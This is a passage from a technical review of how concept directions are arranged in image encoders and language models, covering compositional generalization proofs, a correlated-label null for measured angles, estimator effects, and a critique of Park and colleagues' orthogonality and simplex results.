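Their Proposition 1 covers concepts with two values each. The permitted subsets are either all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half, or all those that consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. Under the three conditions, the representation of combination c = (c₁, …, c_k) must be a sum with one term per concept, and the steps for different concepts must be orthogonal:

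$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i},\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})=0\quad(i\ne j).$$

The representations therefore form a rectangle for two concepts and a box for three.

The case of two concepts shows how the proof works. The four images are z₀₀, z₁₀, z₀₁ and z₁₁, where the first digit gives the colour and the second the shape. The training set may be any three of them. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable data converges to the *maximum-margin* boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. We scale the classifier so that these nearest examples, the *support vectors*, score +1 or −1.

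If we leave out z₁₁, z₁₀ is the only image with colour 1, so it must be a support vector and its colour score is +1. Leaving out each of the other images in turn makes a different image the only one of its colour. By stability, all four readouts are the same, so every image is a support vector and its colour score doesn't depend on its shape. By the same argument, its shape score doesn't depend on its colour.

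The weight vector of a maximum-margin classifier is parallel to the shortest line between the two classes. With z₁₁ left out, this line runs from some point y₁ on the segment between z₀₀ and z₀₁ to z₁₀. With z₀₁ left out, it runs from z₀₀ to some point y₂ on the segment between z₁₀ and z₁₁. By stability both lines have the same length and direction, so z₁₀ − y₁ = y₂ − z₀₀, or z₁₀ + z₀₀ = y₁ + y₂. The shape scores of z₁₀ and z₀₀ are both −1, so the scores of y₁ and y₂ must add up to −2. Since y₁ and y₂ each lie on a segment between an image that scores −1 and one that scores +1, both must score −1, which means y₁ = z₀₀ and y₂ = z₁₀.

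The step from z₀₀ to z₁₀ is therefore parallel to the colour readout's weight vector, and the margin sets its length. By the same argument, the step from z₀₁ to z₁₁ is identical, so each representation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The shape step is likewise parallel to the shape readout's weight vector. Changing the colour does not change the shape score, so the colour and shape steps are orthogonal.

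The converse also holds. If the representations form a box, two images of different colours are closest when they differ only in colour. For every concept, each permitted training set contains a pair that differs only in that concept. This is because the combinations form 2^(k−1) such pairs, so any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations must include both members of at least one pair. The readout is therefore the same whichever set we use.

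The proposition constrains the angles between directions for different concepts, but not how the values of a single concept are arranged, so red, green and blue could form a triangle or lie on a line. It also doesn't apply to hierarchies, because it requires an image for every combination of concept values, and nothing can be a mammal without being an animal.

### How many dimensions the readouts need

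Uselis and colleagues also prove that k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. If three two-valued concepts are represented in a plane, each readout's boundary is a line. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but the concepts have eight combinations. In general, k boundaries in fewer than k dimensions give fewer than 2^k regions. k dimensions are enough because each concept can have its own axis, with value j at position j. For a point at position x on that axis, the score 2jx − j² is highest for the value nearest x.

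Ten colours can therefore lie on a single line and still be read without error, because the right answer only has to score highest. Park and colleagues' simplex argument places a stronger condition on the probabilities and needs nine dimensions for ten categories. Uselis and colleagues show that if all right answers must also have one fixed score and all wrong answers another, the minimum rises to 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k concepts with n values each. Ten concepts with ten values each then need 91 dimensions instead of 10.

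### How much stability assumes

Transferability alone does not guarantee right angles. Suppose the colour step is (1, 0) and the shape step is (0.25, 1), which are 76 degrees apart. For each of the four possible training sets, both maximum-margin readouts classify the missing image correctly. However, the colour readout points along (1, 0) for two of the sets and (4, −1) for the other two, which violates stability. These directions differ by 14 degrees, exactly the amount by which the angle between the steps falls short of a right angle. The shape step can tilt as far as (0.5, 1), which is 63 degrees from the colour step, before transfer fails.

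Stability also requires the same boundary and the same margin every time, because Uselis and colleagues' proof takes the probabilities from the rescaled classifier. Gradient descent on separable data makes the weights grow without bound, so the probabilities for any image that a readout classifies correctly approach 0 or 1. If the proof used the probabilities at that limit, all readouts that transfer would agree on these images, and stability would add no further requirement.

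It requires this even when the training labels are correlated. Colour and shape have a correlation of 0.5 in two of the four training sets above and −0.5 in the other two. Stability therefore assumes that correlations in the readout's training data do not affect the readout. This makes the proposition poor evidence against the correlation null, because it rules out by assumption one of the main ways correlated labels could tilt a measured direction. The proposition also does not address correlations in the encoder's own training data, since the encoder is fixed throughout. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a real encoder learns once from one dataset, and they leave approximate or average stability to future work. In their measurements, image encoders only partly have the predicted structure.

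The sum is also a strong requirement, because it means that changing a concept always moves the representation by the same vector. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found shifts that were only partly aligned. For about 1,000 words, they replaced a neutral prompt around the word with one about, for example, its sensory properties. The resulting shifts typically differed from their average direction by 38 to 50 degrees, compared with 90 degrees if they had no direction in common. This is only indirect evidence about image encoders, because changing a prompt is different from changing a colour in an image.

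### What linear readability alone allows

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that a good linear readout exists, whether or not training would find it from a few examples. A representation is a sum of feature vectors a_i, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and a probe vector b_i reads each feature by a dot product. At most s of the m features are active at once. The paper proves that a number of dimensions proportional to s² log m is enough to read every feature within a fixed error, and that no arrangement can manage with far fewer. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is consistent with the minimum of k dimensions, which applies when all 2^k combinations must be readable.

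For this to work, b_i·a_i must be close to 1 and b_i·a_j close to 0 for every other feature j. These conditions leave the angle between a_i and a_j largely unconstrained. For example, the directions (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy" are 53 degrees apart. The dot product of the "cat" probe (1, −0.75) is still exactly 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", and that of the "happy" probe (0, 1.25) is 1 with "happy" and 0 with "cat".

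Garg and colleagues show how far this can go. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors c_i, a* and b*, and set

$$a_i=c_i+\lambda a^*,\qquad b_i=c_i+\lambda b^*.$$

With λ at about 10, any two feature vectors are about 8 degrees apart, because each consists mostly of a*. Each is also more than 89 degrees from its own probe. The readout still works because the component along a* barely affects the probes' outputs. If the features vary independently, the representations have high variance along a*, so whitening them would shrink that component and spread the feature vectors apart.

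This arrangement needs long vectors. Both a_i and b_i have a length of about 10, whereas a probe along a_i itself would need a length of only 0.1 to give the same reading. The longer probe is a hundred times as sensitive to random noise in the representation. Garg and colleagues prove that if no feature or probe vector is longer than γ and the reading error is below ε, the cosine between two feature vectors is at most

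$$\frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{1-\varepsilon}+\sqrt{1-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\gamma^4}}.$$

This limit approaches zero as the error shrinks to zero if γ is 1. With an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.15 for γ = 1 but 0.59 for γ = 1.1, so near-orthogonality is guaranteed only when the lengths are very close to 1. A maximum-margin classifier also favours short weight vectors. In both theories, then, the right angles come from a restriction on the readout in addition to accuracy.

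### Predictions for image encoders

Neural collapse predicts that the class means of a supervised classifier form a regular simplex when the classes are balanced and the training loss is almost zero. If the classes are unequal in size, Zhao and colleagues' formula predicts that the angles between the means depend on the class sizes. Full collapse also removes any information that doesn't affect the label, so a network that gives brown and white dogs the same label would have no direction for their colour.

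If the classes are combinations, such as red and blue circles and squares, neural collapse predicts a regular simplex with four corners, while Uselis and colleagues' theory predicts a rectangle. In the rectangle, the step from red to blue is the same for circles and squares, whereas in the simplex those two steps are at right angles to each other. In both cases, the colour step averaged over both shapes is orthogonal to the shape step averaged over both colours. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the theories from the averages alone, and also have to check whether the colour step is the same for circles and squares.

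CLIP and SigLIP have no fixed set of classes. We could treat every image-caption pair as its own class, but a regular simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions, and the common CLIP models have only 512 or 768, too few for the number of pairs they are trained on. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a generalized hypothesis that replaces equal angles with an even spread over a sphere, but this doesn't give a particular angle for any two concepts. If caption vectors such as the one for "a photo of a cat" serve as readouts, Uselis and colleagues' theory predicts right angles between attributes to the extent that the encoder meets its conditions. CLIP scales each image and caption vector to length 1, but this doesn't guarantee Garg and colleagues' length condition, which concerns the vector for each feature within an image.

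Neural collapse theory makes no prediction for DINO and MAE, because they are trained without class labels. Uselis and colleagues' proposition applies to them just as it does to CLIP, because researchers can train the readouts after the encoder is trained. If generalization produces right angles, they should appear in any encoder whose readouts transfer stably to new combinations, whether or not the encoder has named outputs. If the readouts are accurate but do not transfer stably, Garg and colleagues' result allows almost any angle.

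## The angles expected from correlated labels alone

If a linear readout can reproduce each of two labels, the angle between the two readouts in whitened coordinates depends only on the correlation between the labels, whatever else the encoder has learned. Accurate readouts don't determine the angle between the concept directions in the encoder's own coordinates.

### From a correlation to an angle

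For example, a dataset might have four French texts, three of them about men, and four English texts, one of them about men. We can write the French label as a list of eight numbers, 1 for French and 0 for English, and subtract the average, which makes the entries ½ and −½. We can do the same for the male label. The two lists agree in six places and disagree in two, so their dot product is (6 − 2)/4 = 1. Each has a squared length of 2, so their cosine is 0.5 and the angle between them is 60 degrees.

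The correlation between the two labels is also 0.5, because the usual correlation formula gives the cosine between two centred lists. *Optimized Feature Space Learning for Generating Efficient Binary Codes for Image Retrieval* (2020) uses the same identity to interpret a method that aligns image features with labels.

So far, this angle exists only in a space with one axis per text. Linear readouts carry it into the model's representation space. Let X be a matrix with one row of centred activations per example, let Σ = XᵀX/n be their covariance, and let a and b be the centred labels of the n examples. Suppose that two weight vectors reproduce the labels exactly, so Xw_A = a and Xw_B = b. Whitening turns an activation x into z = Σ^{-1/2}x, so the weight vector must become v = Σ^{1/2}w to give the same score. It follows that

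$$\cos(v_A,v_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a||b|}=r,$$

and the angle is arccos r. This is the correlation null. The encoder enters the derivation only through the assumption that both labels are linearly readable.

Image-model researchers have long known that correlated labels change the angles between concept directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes the alignment of the "beard" and "mustache" directions to how often beards and mustaches appear together. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) suggests that the directions for mutually exclusive concepts, whose labels correlate negatively, could be more than 90 degrees apart.

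Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, used the labels themselves as vectors. Their "label basis" represents each concept by its list of zeros and ones over the training images. They treat it as the ground truth, so a model does well if its concept vectors have the same neighbours as the label vectors. The derivation above suggests a less generous reading, at least in whitened coordinates, where any encoder with exact readouts would match the labels. (Their lists are not centred, which matters for angles. Two unrelated concepts that each appear in half the images would have a cosine of 0.5 before centring and 0 after it.)

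### When the readouts make mistakes

The middle expression in the derivation, like the cosine under the causal inner product, is always the correlation between two sets of readings, even if they don't match the labels exactly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) calls it the *Mahalanobis cosine* and uses it to predict whether a probe trained on one kind of truthful and untruthful text will work on another. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

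*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the comparison to three language models and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. The Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every setting, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore a good measure of whether two probes will behave alike, but it is not independent evidence about how the encoder arranges concepts.

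For least-squares readouts, we can calculate how far errors move the angle away from arccos r. Let R_A² be the share of the variance in label A that its readout explains, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of the two readouts. Each readout's errors are uncorrelated with both sets of outputs, so

$$\cos(v_A,v_B)=\frac{r-\rho\sqrt{(1-R_A^2)(1-R_B^2)}}{R_A R_B}.$$

If r = 0.5 and both readouts explain 80% of the variance, uncorrelated errors give a cosine of 0.625, or an angle of 51 degrees. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the cosine is 0.4 and the angle is 66 degrees. A small departure from arccos r is therefore weak evidence against the null unless researchers also report how accurate the readouts are and whether they fail on the same examples.

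The formula also applies to mean differences. The least-squares weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference, and converting them to whitened coordinates multiplies them by Σ^{1/2}. The result is proportional to Σ^{-1/2} times the mean difference, which is the whitened mean difference.

### The same angle from noise

With few enough examples, the null holds exactly even if the activations contain no information about either concept. The reason is an identity that Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive for another purpose. Let Z be the matrix of whitened activations. If the n centred examples span n − 1 dimensions, the most they can, then

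$$ZZ^\top=(n-1)H,$$

where H is the matrix that subtracts the average from a list of n numbers. The whitened mean difference for label A is a positive multiple of Zᵀa. The dot product of Zᵀa and Zᵀb is aᵀZZᵀb = (n − 1) a·b, so their cosine is r. Holstege and colleagues also show that when half the labels are positive, the maximum-margin classifier on the whitened data points in the direction of the whitened mean difference, so such probes give the same angle.

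Geometrically, whitening gives every example the same length and every pair of examples the same dot product, so the examples are the corners of a regular simplex. Only the labels then distinguish one group of corners from another. With four examples, the simplex is a regular tetrahedron. If examples 1 and 2 have concept A and examples 1 and 3 have concept B, each concept's mean difference lies along a line joining the midpoints of two opposite edges. These two lines are perpendicular in any regular tetrahedron, whatever the four inputs were.

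A few hundred labelled sentences in a model with 4,096 dimensions normally meet the condition. The condition applies when researchers whiten with the covariance of the same examples they use to estimate the directions. It doesn't cover Park and colleagues' whitening, which uses the whole vocabulary of LLaMA-2, about eight times as many tokens as dimensions.

Having more examples than dimensions doesn't entirely remove the problem. If the activations are pure noise, each coordinate of the two mean differences is a weighted sum of the same random values, with weights a for one and b for the other. Across coordinates, these sums have a correlation of about r. In a thousand dimensions with r = 0.5, the angle between the mean differences would typically be within two degrees of 60. This happens even without whitening if the noise is independent and equally large in every coordinate. If the activations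 contain the concepts, the noise contributes less to the directions as the number of examples grows.

Neuroscientists had a related problem when comparing patterns of brain activity between tasks. *Representational structure or task structure?* describes a task with 16 conditions and fixed rules for which condition can follow which. Using regression to estimate an activity pattern for each condition gave a highly structured table of similarities, but so did the same analysis of white noise. *BrainIAK*, a toolkit for analysing brain images, attributes such false structure to noise that persists over time combined with correlations in the experimental design. Regression can also reverse the sign of the cosine. If we fit two labels jointly to noise, overestimating one label's effect goes with underestimating the other's, so the cosine between the estimated patterns is about −r instead of r.

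### How the null reproduces the claimed patterns

Uncorrelated labels have r = 0, so the null gives 90 degrees for independent concepts.

For k mutually exclusive classes of equal size, each label is 1 for 1/k of the examples. Each label has variance (k − 1)/k², and any two labels have covariance −1/k² because they are never 1 together. Their correlation is therefore −1/(k − 1), which is also the cosine between the directions from the center of a regular simplex to two of its k vertices. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) often found negative cosines between the directions of mutually exclusive concepts such as red and blue. They suggest that the model encodes the reasoning that a red object can't be blue. But a negative label correlation can make the cosine between the measured directions negative without any such reasoning.

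When classes differ in size, the null and neural collapse predict different angles in ordinary coordinates but the same angles after whitening. In the earlier example of four classes, two of them seven times as large as the others, the null gives 141 degrees between the large classes and 94 degrees between the small ones. Zhao and colleagues' formula for the class means gave 102 degrees between the large classes and 127 degrees between the small ones, so the wider angle is between the small classes instead. Whitening those fully collapsed class means gives 141 and 94 degrees again, because every label can be read exactly from a collapsed network.

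Hierarchies take one more step. Suppose that half the examples show an animal and one in eight shows a mammal. If p is the frequency of the parent and q that of the child, the correlation between their labels is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.125\times0.5}{0.5\times0.875}}\approx0.378,$$

which gives an angle of about 68 degrees. A regression of the mammal label on the animal label has a slope of q/p = 0.25, the share of animals that are mammals. What remains after subtracting a quarter of the animal label from the mammal label is uncorrelated with the animal label, as in any least-squares regression. In whitened coordinates, the mammal readout minus a quarter of the animal readout is therefore orthogonal to the animal readout.

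Hierarchical orthogonality subtracts the whole parent vector instead of a quarter of it. The null also reproduces this version if we represent each concept by the average of its whitened examples minus the average of all examples. The resulting animal vector points in the same direction as the animal readout. An exact readout gives every animal the same score, so the mammal and animal vectors have the same dot product with the animal vector. Their difference is therefore orthogonal to the animal vector.

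The squared length of a concept's vector in this construction is (1 − p)/p, where p is the concept's frequency. It is 1 for animal and 7 for mammal. Rarer concepts have longer vectors, and a child is always rarer than its parent, so vectors get longer as concepts get more specific, which is another consequence of Park and colleagues' theory. With no more examples than dimensions, both results would hold for random inputs labelled "animal" and "mammal" at these frequencies.

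### How the estimator changes the angle

The formula arccos r describes readouts and mean differences in whitened coordinates. Other estimates can give quite different angles for the same representation.

Suppose an encoder records language along one coordinate (+1 for French, −1 for English) and sex along another (+1 for male, −1 for female). Changing the language moves the representation along (1, 0), and changing the sex moves it along (0, 1), so the encoder's two concept directions are orthogonal. Now suppose both values of each concept are equally common and r = 0.5. The two coordinates then have the same sign in three quarters of the examples.

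A probe for language can use only the first coordinate, and a probe for sex only the second, so their weight vectors are 90 degrees apart. But the French examples average 0.5 on the second coordinate, because most are about men, and the English examples average −0.5. The mean difference for language is therefore (2, 1), and by the same reasoning the one for sex is (1, 2). The cosine between these two differences is 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of 36.9 degrees. For any label correlation r, the cosine is 2r/(1 + r²).

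| Estimate | Coordinates | Cosine | Angle at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Original | 0 | 90° |
| Matched pairs | Whitened | −r | 120° |
| Probe weights | Original | 0 | 90° |
| Probe weights | Whitened | r | 60° |
| Mean differences | Original | 2r/(1 + r²) | 36.9° |
| Mean differences | Whitened | r | 60° |

Matched pairs give 120 degrees after whitening because the data vary most along (1, 1), and whitening compresses that direction and stretches (1, −1). Probe weights require the opposite transformation to keep the same scores, a reversal that Ying and colleagues point out in a footnote. Transforming the weights as if they were data would give 120 degrees instead of 60.

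The angle between probes also depends on how strongly training penalizes large weights. Without a penalty, the least-squares probes in this example are 90 degrees apart. As the penalty grows, they turn towards the mean differences, and the angle falls towards 36.9 degrees. When the penalty equals the variance of each coordinate, the angle is 58 degrees, which is close to arccos 0.5 (60 degrees) only by coincidence.

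*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) looks for a direction that separates true from false statements. It uses both the mean difference and a version corrected by the inverse of the covariance within the two groups. In this example, the correction would change the angle from 36.9 to 90 degrees, given a little noise to make that covariance invertible. The paper finds that its mean-difference method classifies about as accurately as logistic regression, and that its directions influence the model's output more. Both kinds of direction are useful, so the null angle has to be computed with the same estimator as the measured angle.

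A whitened angle of 60 degrees also doesn't mean that the probes confuse the two concepts, since each probe in the example responds only to its own concept. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on photographs in which the type of bird correlates with the background. Whitening improved a probe's accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. The probe became less dependent on the misleading correlation, even though exact readouts for bird and background would still be at an angle of arccos r in whitened coordinates.

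### Random directions, centring and averaging

Some regular angles arise without correlated labels or whitening. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the exact distributions of the angles between random directions. If we rotate the space so that one of the two unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and have the same expected value, so each is 1/d on average, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d.

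In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, which puts the angle about one degree from a right angle. Twenty-seven random directions form 351 pairs, and the largest deviation among them would typically be about three times that size, so all 351 angles would lie between roughly 87 and 93 degrees.

Activations may vary in fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for activations with 8,192 coordinates. If concept directions vary within about 100 dimensions, chance produces cosines of about 0.1, or deviations of nearly six degrees from 90. Researchers who assumed 8,192 dimensions would expect deviations of about 0.6 degrees and could mistake chance deviations for a meaningful relationship between concepts.

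In a space with many dimensions, centring random vectors of similar length turns them into an approximate simplex. If k orthogonal vectors of length L have their average subtracted, each new vector has a squared length of L²(1 − 1/k) and any two have a dot product of −L²/k, so the cosine between them is −1/(k − 1). Random vectors in such a space are nearly orthogonal, so after centring, each pairwise cosine is close to this value, not only the average. Evenly spaced siblings are therefore weak evidence for a learned simplex when the space has many dimensions.

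The edges can be equal without centring. *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) cites a result by Hall, Marron and Neeman that, under some conditions, a fixed number of data points approaches a regular simplex as the dimension grows. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues for similar reasons that Park and colleagues' results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

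Kopteva (2026) found this effect in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*. She collected posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and divided each sample into three groups by age. She then averaged the text embeddings in each group and subtracted the average of the whole sample. The three vectors were about 120 degrees apart. Three vectors of equal length that sum to zero must form this angle, so she rejected the pattern as evidence about the agents.

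Averaging produces right angles between parents and children in a similar way. If a parent vector p is the average of its k child vectors c₁, …, c_k, then

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c_i-p)\cdot p=p\cdot p-p\cdot p=0.$$

The step from parent to child is therefore orthogonal to the parent on average, though a single step may not be. For example, if the children are at (3, 1) and (1, −1), the parent is (2, 0), and the two steps form angles of 45 and 135 degrees with it. But if the children are orthogonal to each other and equally long, as random vectors nearly are, every step is exactly orthogonal to the parent.

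### What a result must show

Researchers can test whether correlated labels alone explain an angle by keeping the encoder fixed and varying how strongly the two concepts correlate in samples drawn from the same set of images. In the example with language and sex, the angle between mean differences would fall from 90 to 36.9 degrees as r rose from 0 to 0.5, while the angle from matched pairs would stay at 90. An angle that changes with the sample can't be a property of the encoder alone, but one that stays the same may still reflect correlations in the encoder's training data. Researchers can detect that influence only by comparing encoders trained on different data.

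A shuffled control checks for angles that the labels produce alone. Researchers randomly reassign the pairs of labels among the examples, keeping each pair intact. This preserves r but breaks the connection between the labels and the inputs. If the angle stays the same, it can't be evidence that the encoder represents the concepts. It will stay exactly the same in whitened coordinates when there are no more examples than dimensions. The probes must also predict the labels of new examples, since probes that have only memorized noise can form the same angle.

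Directions estimated from the same examples share sampling noise, which can raise their cosine, so they should be compared using separate examples. *From Stories to Features* (2026) estimates directions for 1,036 concepts from short stories, splits each concept's stories into two halves, and compares each concept with its nearest neighbour across halves. It also compares the two estimates of the same concept to measure their reliability. This second comparison matters for claims of orthogonality because independent noise moves every cosine towards zero. If the two estimates of each concept have a cosine of 0.8, two concepts with a true cosine of 0.5 will have an estimated cosine of 0.4 across halves, or an angle of 66 degrees instead of 60.

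For hierarchies, researchers should estimate the parent vector from examples that don't also define the children, and report the angle for each child as well as the average. They should compare these angles with those from random groups of the same sizes, nested in the same way. The angles for real categories are evidence of a learned hierarchy only if they are closer to 90 degrees than those for the random groups, and both are estimated equally reliably. This test doesn't work if the data are whitened with the examples' own covariance and there are too few examples, because the random groups will then be exactly orthogonal too.

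Equal angles between siblings are more surprising when random directions would give widely varying angles. In ten effective dimensions, random directions typically have cosines of about ±0.3, so four centred class means that were all close to 109.5 degrees apart would be hard to attribute to chance. Unequal angles can also be informative. If cat and dog are closer together than cat and eagle, and the difference recurs in separate halves of the data when all classes are equally common, neither centring nor the correlation between the class labels explains it.

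## Measurements in language models and the random-concept objection

Park and colleagues tested their theory on the unembedding vectors of several language models, and most of the angles matched its predictions. In 2024, critics ran the published code on meaningless groups of words and got very similar plots. Much of their objection is right, because nesting word lists is enough to produce right angles between parents and children, and almost any small set of word groups forms a simplex. But random words do not reproduce everything in the data.

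### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

Each of the 27 concepts Park and colleagues studied in LLaMA-2 is a change that a pair of words can express. Most are grammatical, such as "accept" to "accepts" or "album" to "albums". The others include male to female, country to capital, frequent to infrequent ("bad" to "terrible") and four pairs of languages. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which ruled out many candidates because LLaMA-2 splits words such as "princess" into several tokens. That left 63 pairs for singular and plural nouns, but only 11 for male and female and four for pronouns and possessives.

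Each concept's direction is the average difference between the two words in each of its pairs. The test for whether the pairs share a direction leaves out one pair at a time, averages the rest and projects the omitted difference onto that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted pairs lined up with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the change from a thing to its part, such as "bus" to "seats". Since a concept can fail this test, passing it is good evidence that a direction exists, but not evidence about the angle between two directions.

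Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal to each other, but random directions are too, and a direction averaged from a handful of noisy pairs is partly random. For example, the pairs used for the thing-to-part direction have little in common, so their average is mostly noise. We would expect that noise to be nearly orthogonal to the other concept directions, just as a well-estimated separable concept would be.

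Whitening changed some angles as the theory requires. In ordinary coordinates, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many concepts that should be separable from it, and whitening made these overlaps much smaller. In Gemma-2B, the angles reflected the concepts' meanings only after whitening. Park and colleagues suggest that the location of the origin may matter in Gemma, which uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. However, whitening could reduce overlaps for a reason unrelated to separability. If word vectors vary mostly along a few axes, directions for many concepts can overlap along those axes, and whitening reduces that overlap whatever the concepts mean.

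### Overlaps from shared endpoints

The cosines that stayed large under the causal inner product form blocks, one for the ten verb concepts and one for the four language pairs. Park and colleagues attribute the blocks to semantic similarity. But many concepts in a block also share an endpoint, which is enough to produce an overlap. Suppose that English, French, German and Spanish have vectors e, f, g and s, all equally long and orthogonal to each other. Then

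$$\cos(f-e,\;g-f)=\frac{-f\cdot f}{2\,f\cdot f}=-\frac12,\qquad \cos(f-e,\;s-g)=0.$$

In LLaMA-2, the English-to-French direction overlaps strongly with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, and is nearly orthogonal to German-to-Spanish. Six of the verb concepts have the same structure. They are the six possible changes among four verb forms ("add", "adds", "adding" and "added"), and 12 of the 15 pairs of changes share a form. A cosine with an absolute value of about one half within these groups therefore doesn't require any similarity between the languages or the verb forms.

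The direction from lower case to upper case overlaps with the direction for every language pair except French-to-Spanish, and shared endpoints don't explain this. Park and colleagues point out that French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, whereas German capitalizes all nouns and English only proper nouns. This overlap is more informative than overlap from shared endpoints, because a causal cosine is a correlation across the vocabulary and capital letters should correlate with being German.

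### Steering repeats the measurement

In the same experiment, Park and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They multiplied the male-to-female direction γ̄ by Cov(γ)⁻¹ to get a steering direction, then added α times that direction to the final context vector for 15 prompts such as "Long live the". The odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while the odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed.

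This result is less independent of the angles than it seems. The change in the log-odds of "King" over "king" is

$$\alpha\,\bar\gamma^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\big(\gamma(\text{King})-\gamma(\text{king})\big),$$

which doesn't contain the context vector. All 15 prompts must therefore give the same shift, and its size is just α times the causal inner product of the gender direction with one capitalized pair. So the experiment measures the angle again for a single pair of words, in different units.

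The most likely next word after steering depends on the prompt. After "Long live the", it changed from "king" to "Queen" at α = 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" ranked no higher than second, behind "woman". Steering changed the sex of the ruler in both cases, but it did not always produce the female counterpart of the original word.

### WordNet categories in Gemma

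The test of hierarchies covers far more concepts. Park and colleagues treated each WordNet entry as a category containing its own words and those of every entry below it, so "dog" counts as both a mammal and an animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept only categories with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

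They first whitened the unembedding vectors using all 256,000 tokens. If g_w is the whitened vector of a random word in category w, the category's estimated vector is

$$\ell_w=\big(u\cdot\mathbb E[g_w]\big)\,u,\qquad u\propto\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb E[g_w],$$

where u has length 1 and † denotes a pseudo-inverse. This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. It starts from the category's average and gives more weight to directions along which the category's words agree, because the theory requires such agreement. With perhaps 50 words in 2,048 dimensions, the sample covariance is too poorly determined to use directly, so they stabilize it with a standard shrinkage method. The result is similar to the plain average, but gives less scattered readings.

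To test whether such vectors exist, they estimated each one from 70% of a category's words and applied it to the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out members also scored close to 0. The words of a real category therefore share a direction that a random group lacks.

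The shuffled comparison somewhat exaggerates this contrast. Shuffling separates "dog" from "dogs" and "Dog", which probably have similar vectors, and a random split can put one form in the training set and another in the test set. If each noun had four forms whose whitened vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.3, a random collection of nouns, with all their forms, would score about 0.4 on held-out forms even though the nouns had nothing in common. Scores near 1 are well above this, but splitting by noun instead of by form would be a cleaner test.

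They also steered along contrasts between categories and measured how the log-odds changed. The figures below are averages over all pairs of words, with standard deviations.

| Direction added | Change for the same contrast | Narrower contrast | Change for the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
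| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages agree with the theory, but the standard deviations show how far individual words depart from it. Under the theory, moving from plant to animal should not change the odds of any mammal word over any reptile word, but a typical shift of 1.2 multiplies or divides those odds by about 3.3. In whitened coordinates, the projections of vocabulary words onto any direction have a variance of 1, so the difference between two random words has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The spread within a narrower contrast is therefore close to what a random steering direction would give. Park and colleagues also estimated these vectors from all the words in each category, including the ones they then measured.

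Gemma's vectors also showed hierarchical orthogonality. Cosines between a parent's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors were close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies. Results for nouns were similar in LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were no longer close to 0.

### The objection

The critics ran the same code on made-up categories of about 100 unrelated words each and found the same right angles and simplex shapes as for animals. They then replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model, and the animal categories still showed both. They concluded that the results follow trivially from whitening in a space with thousands of dimensions.

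Their argument needs to be more specific, because near-orthogonality alone does not make the parent p orthogonal to the step c − p. That requires p·c to equal |p|². If p and c are unrelated vectors of equal length, p·c is about 0, and the angle between p and c − p is about 135 degrees. Park and colleagues found something like this when they replaced each parent with a random category, which gave cosines far from 0.

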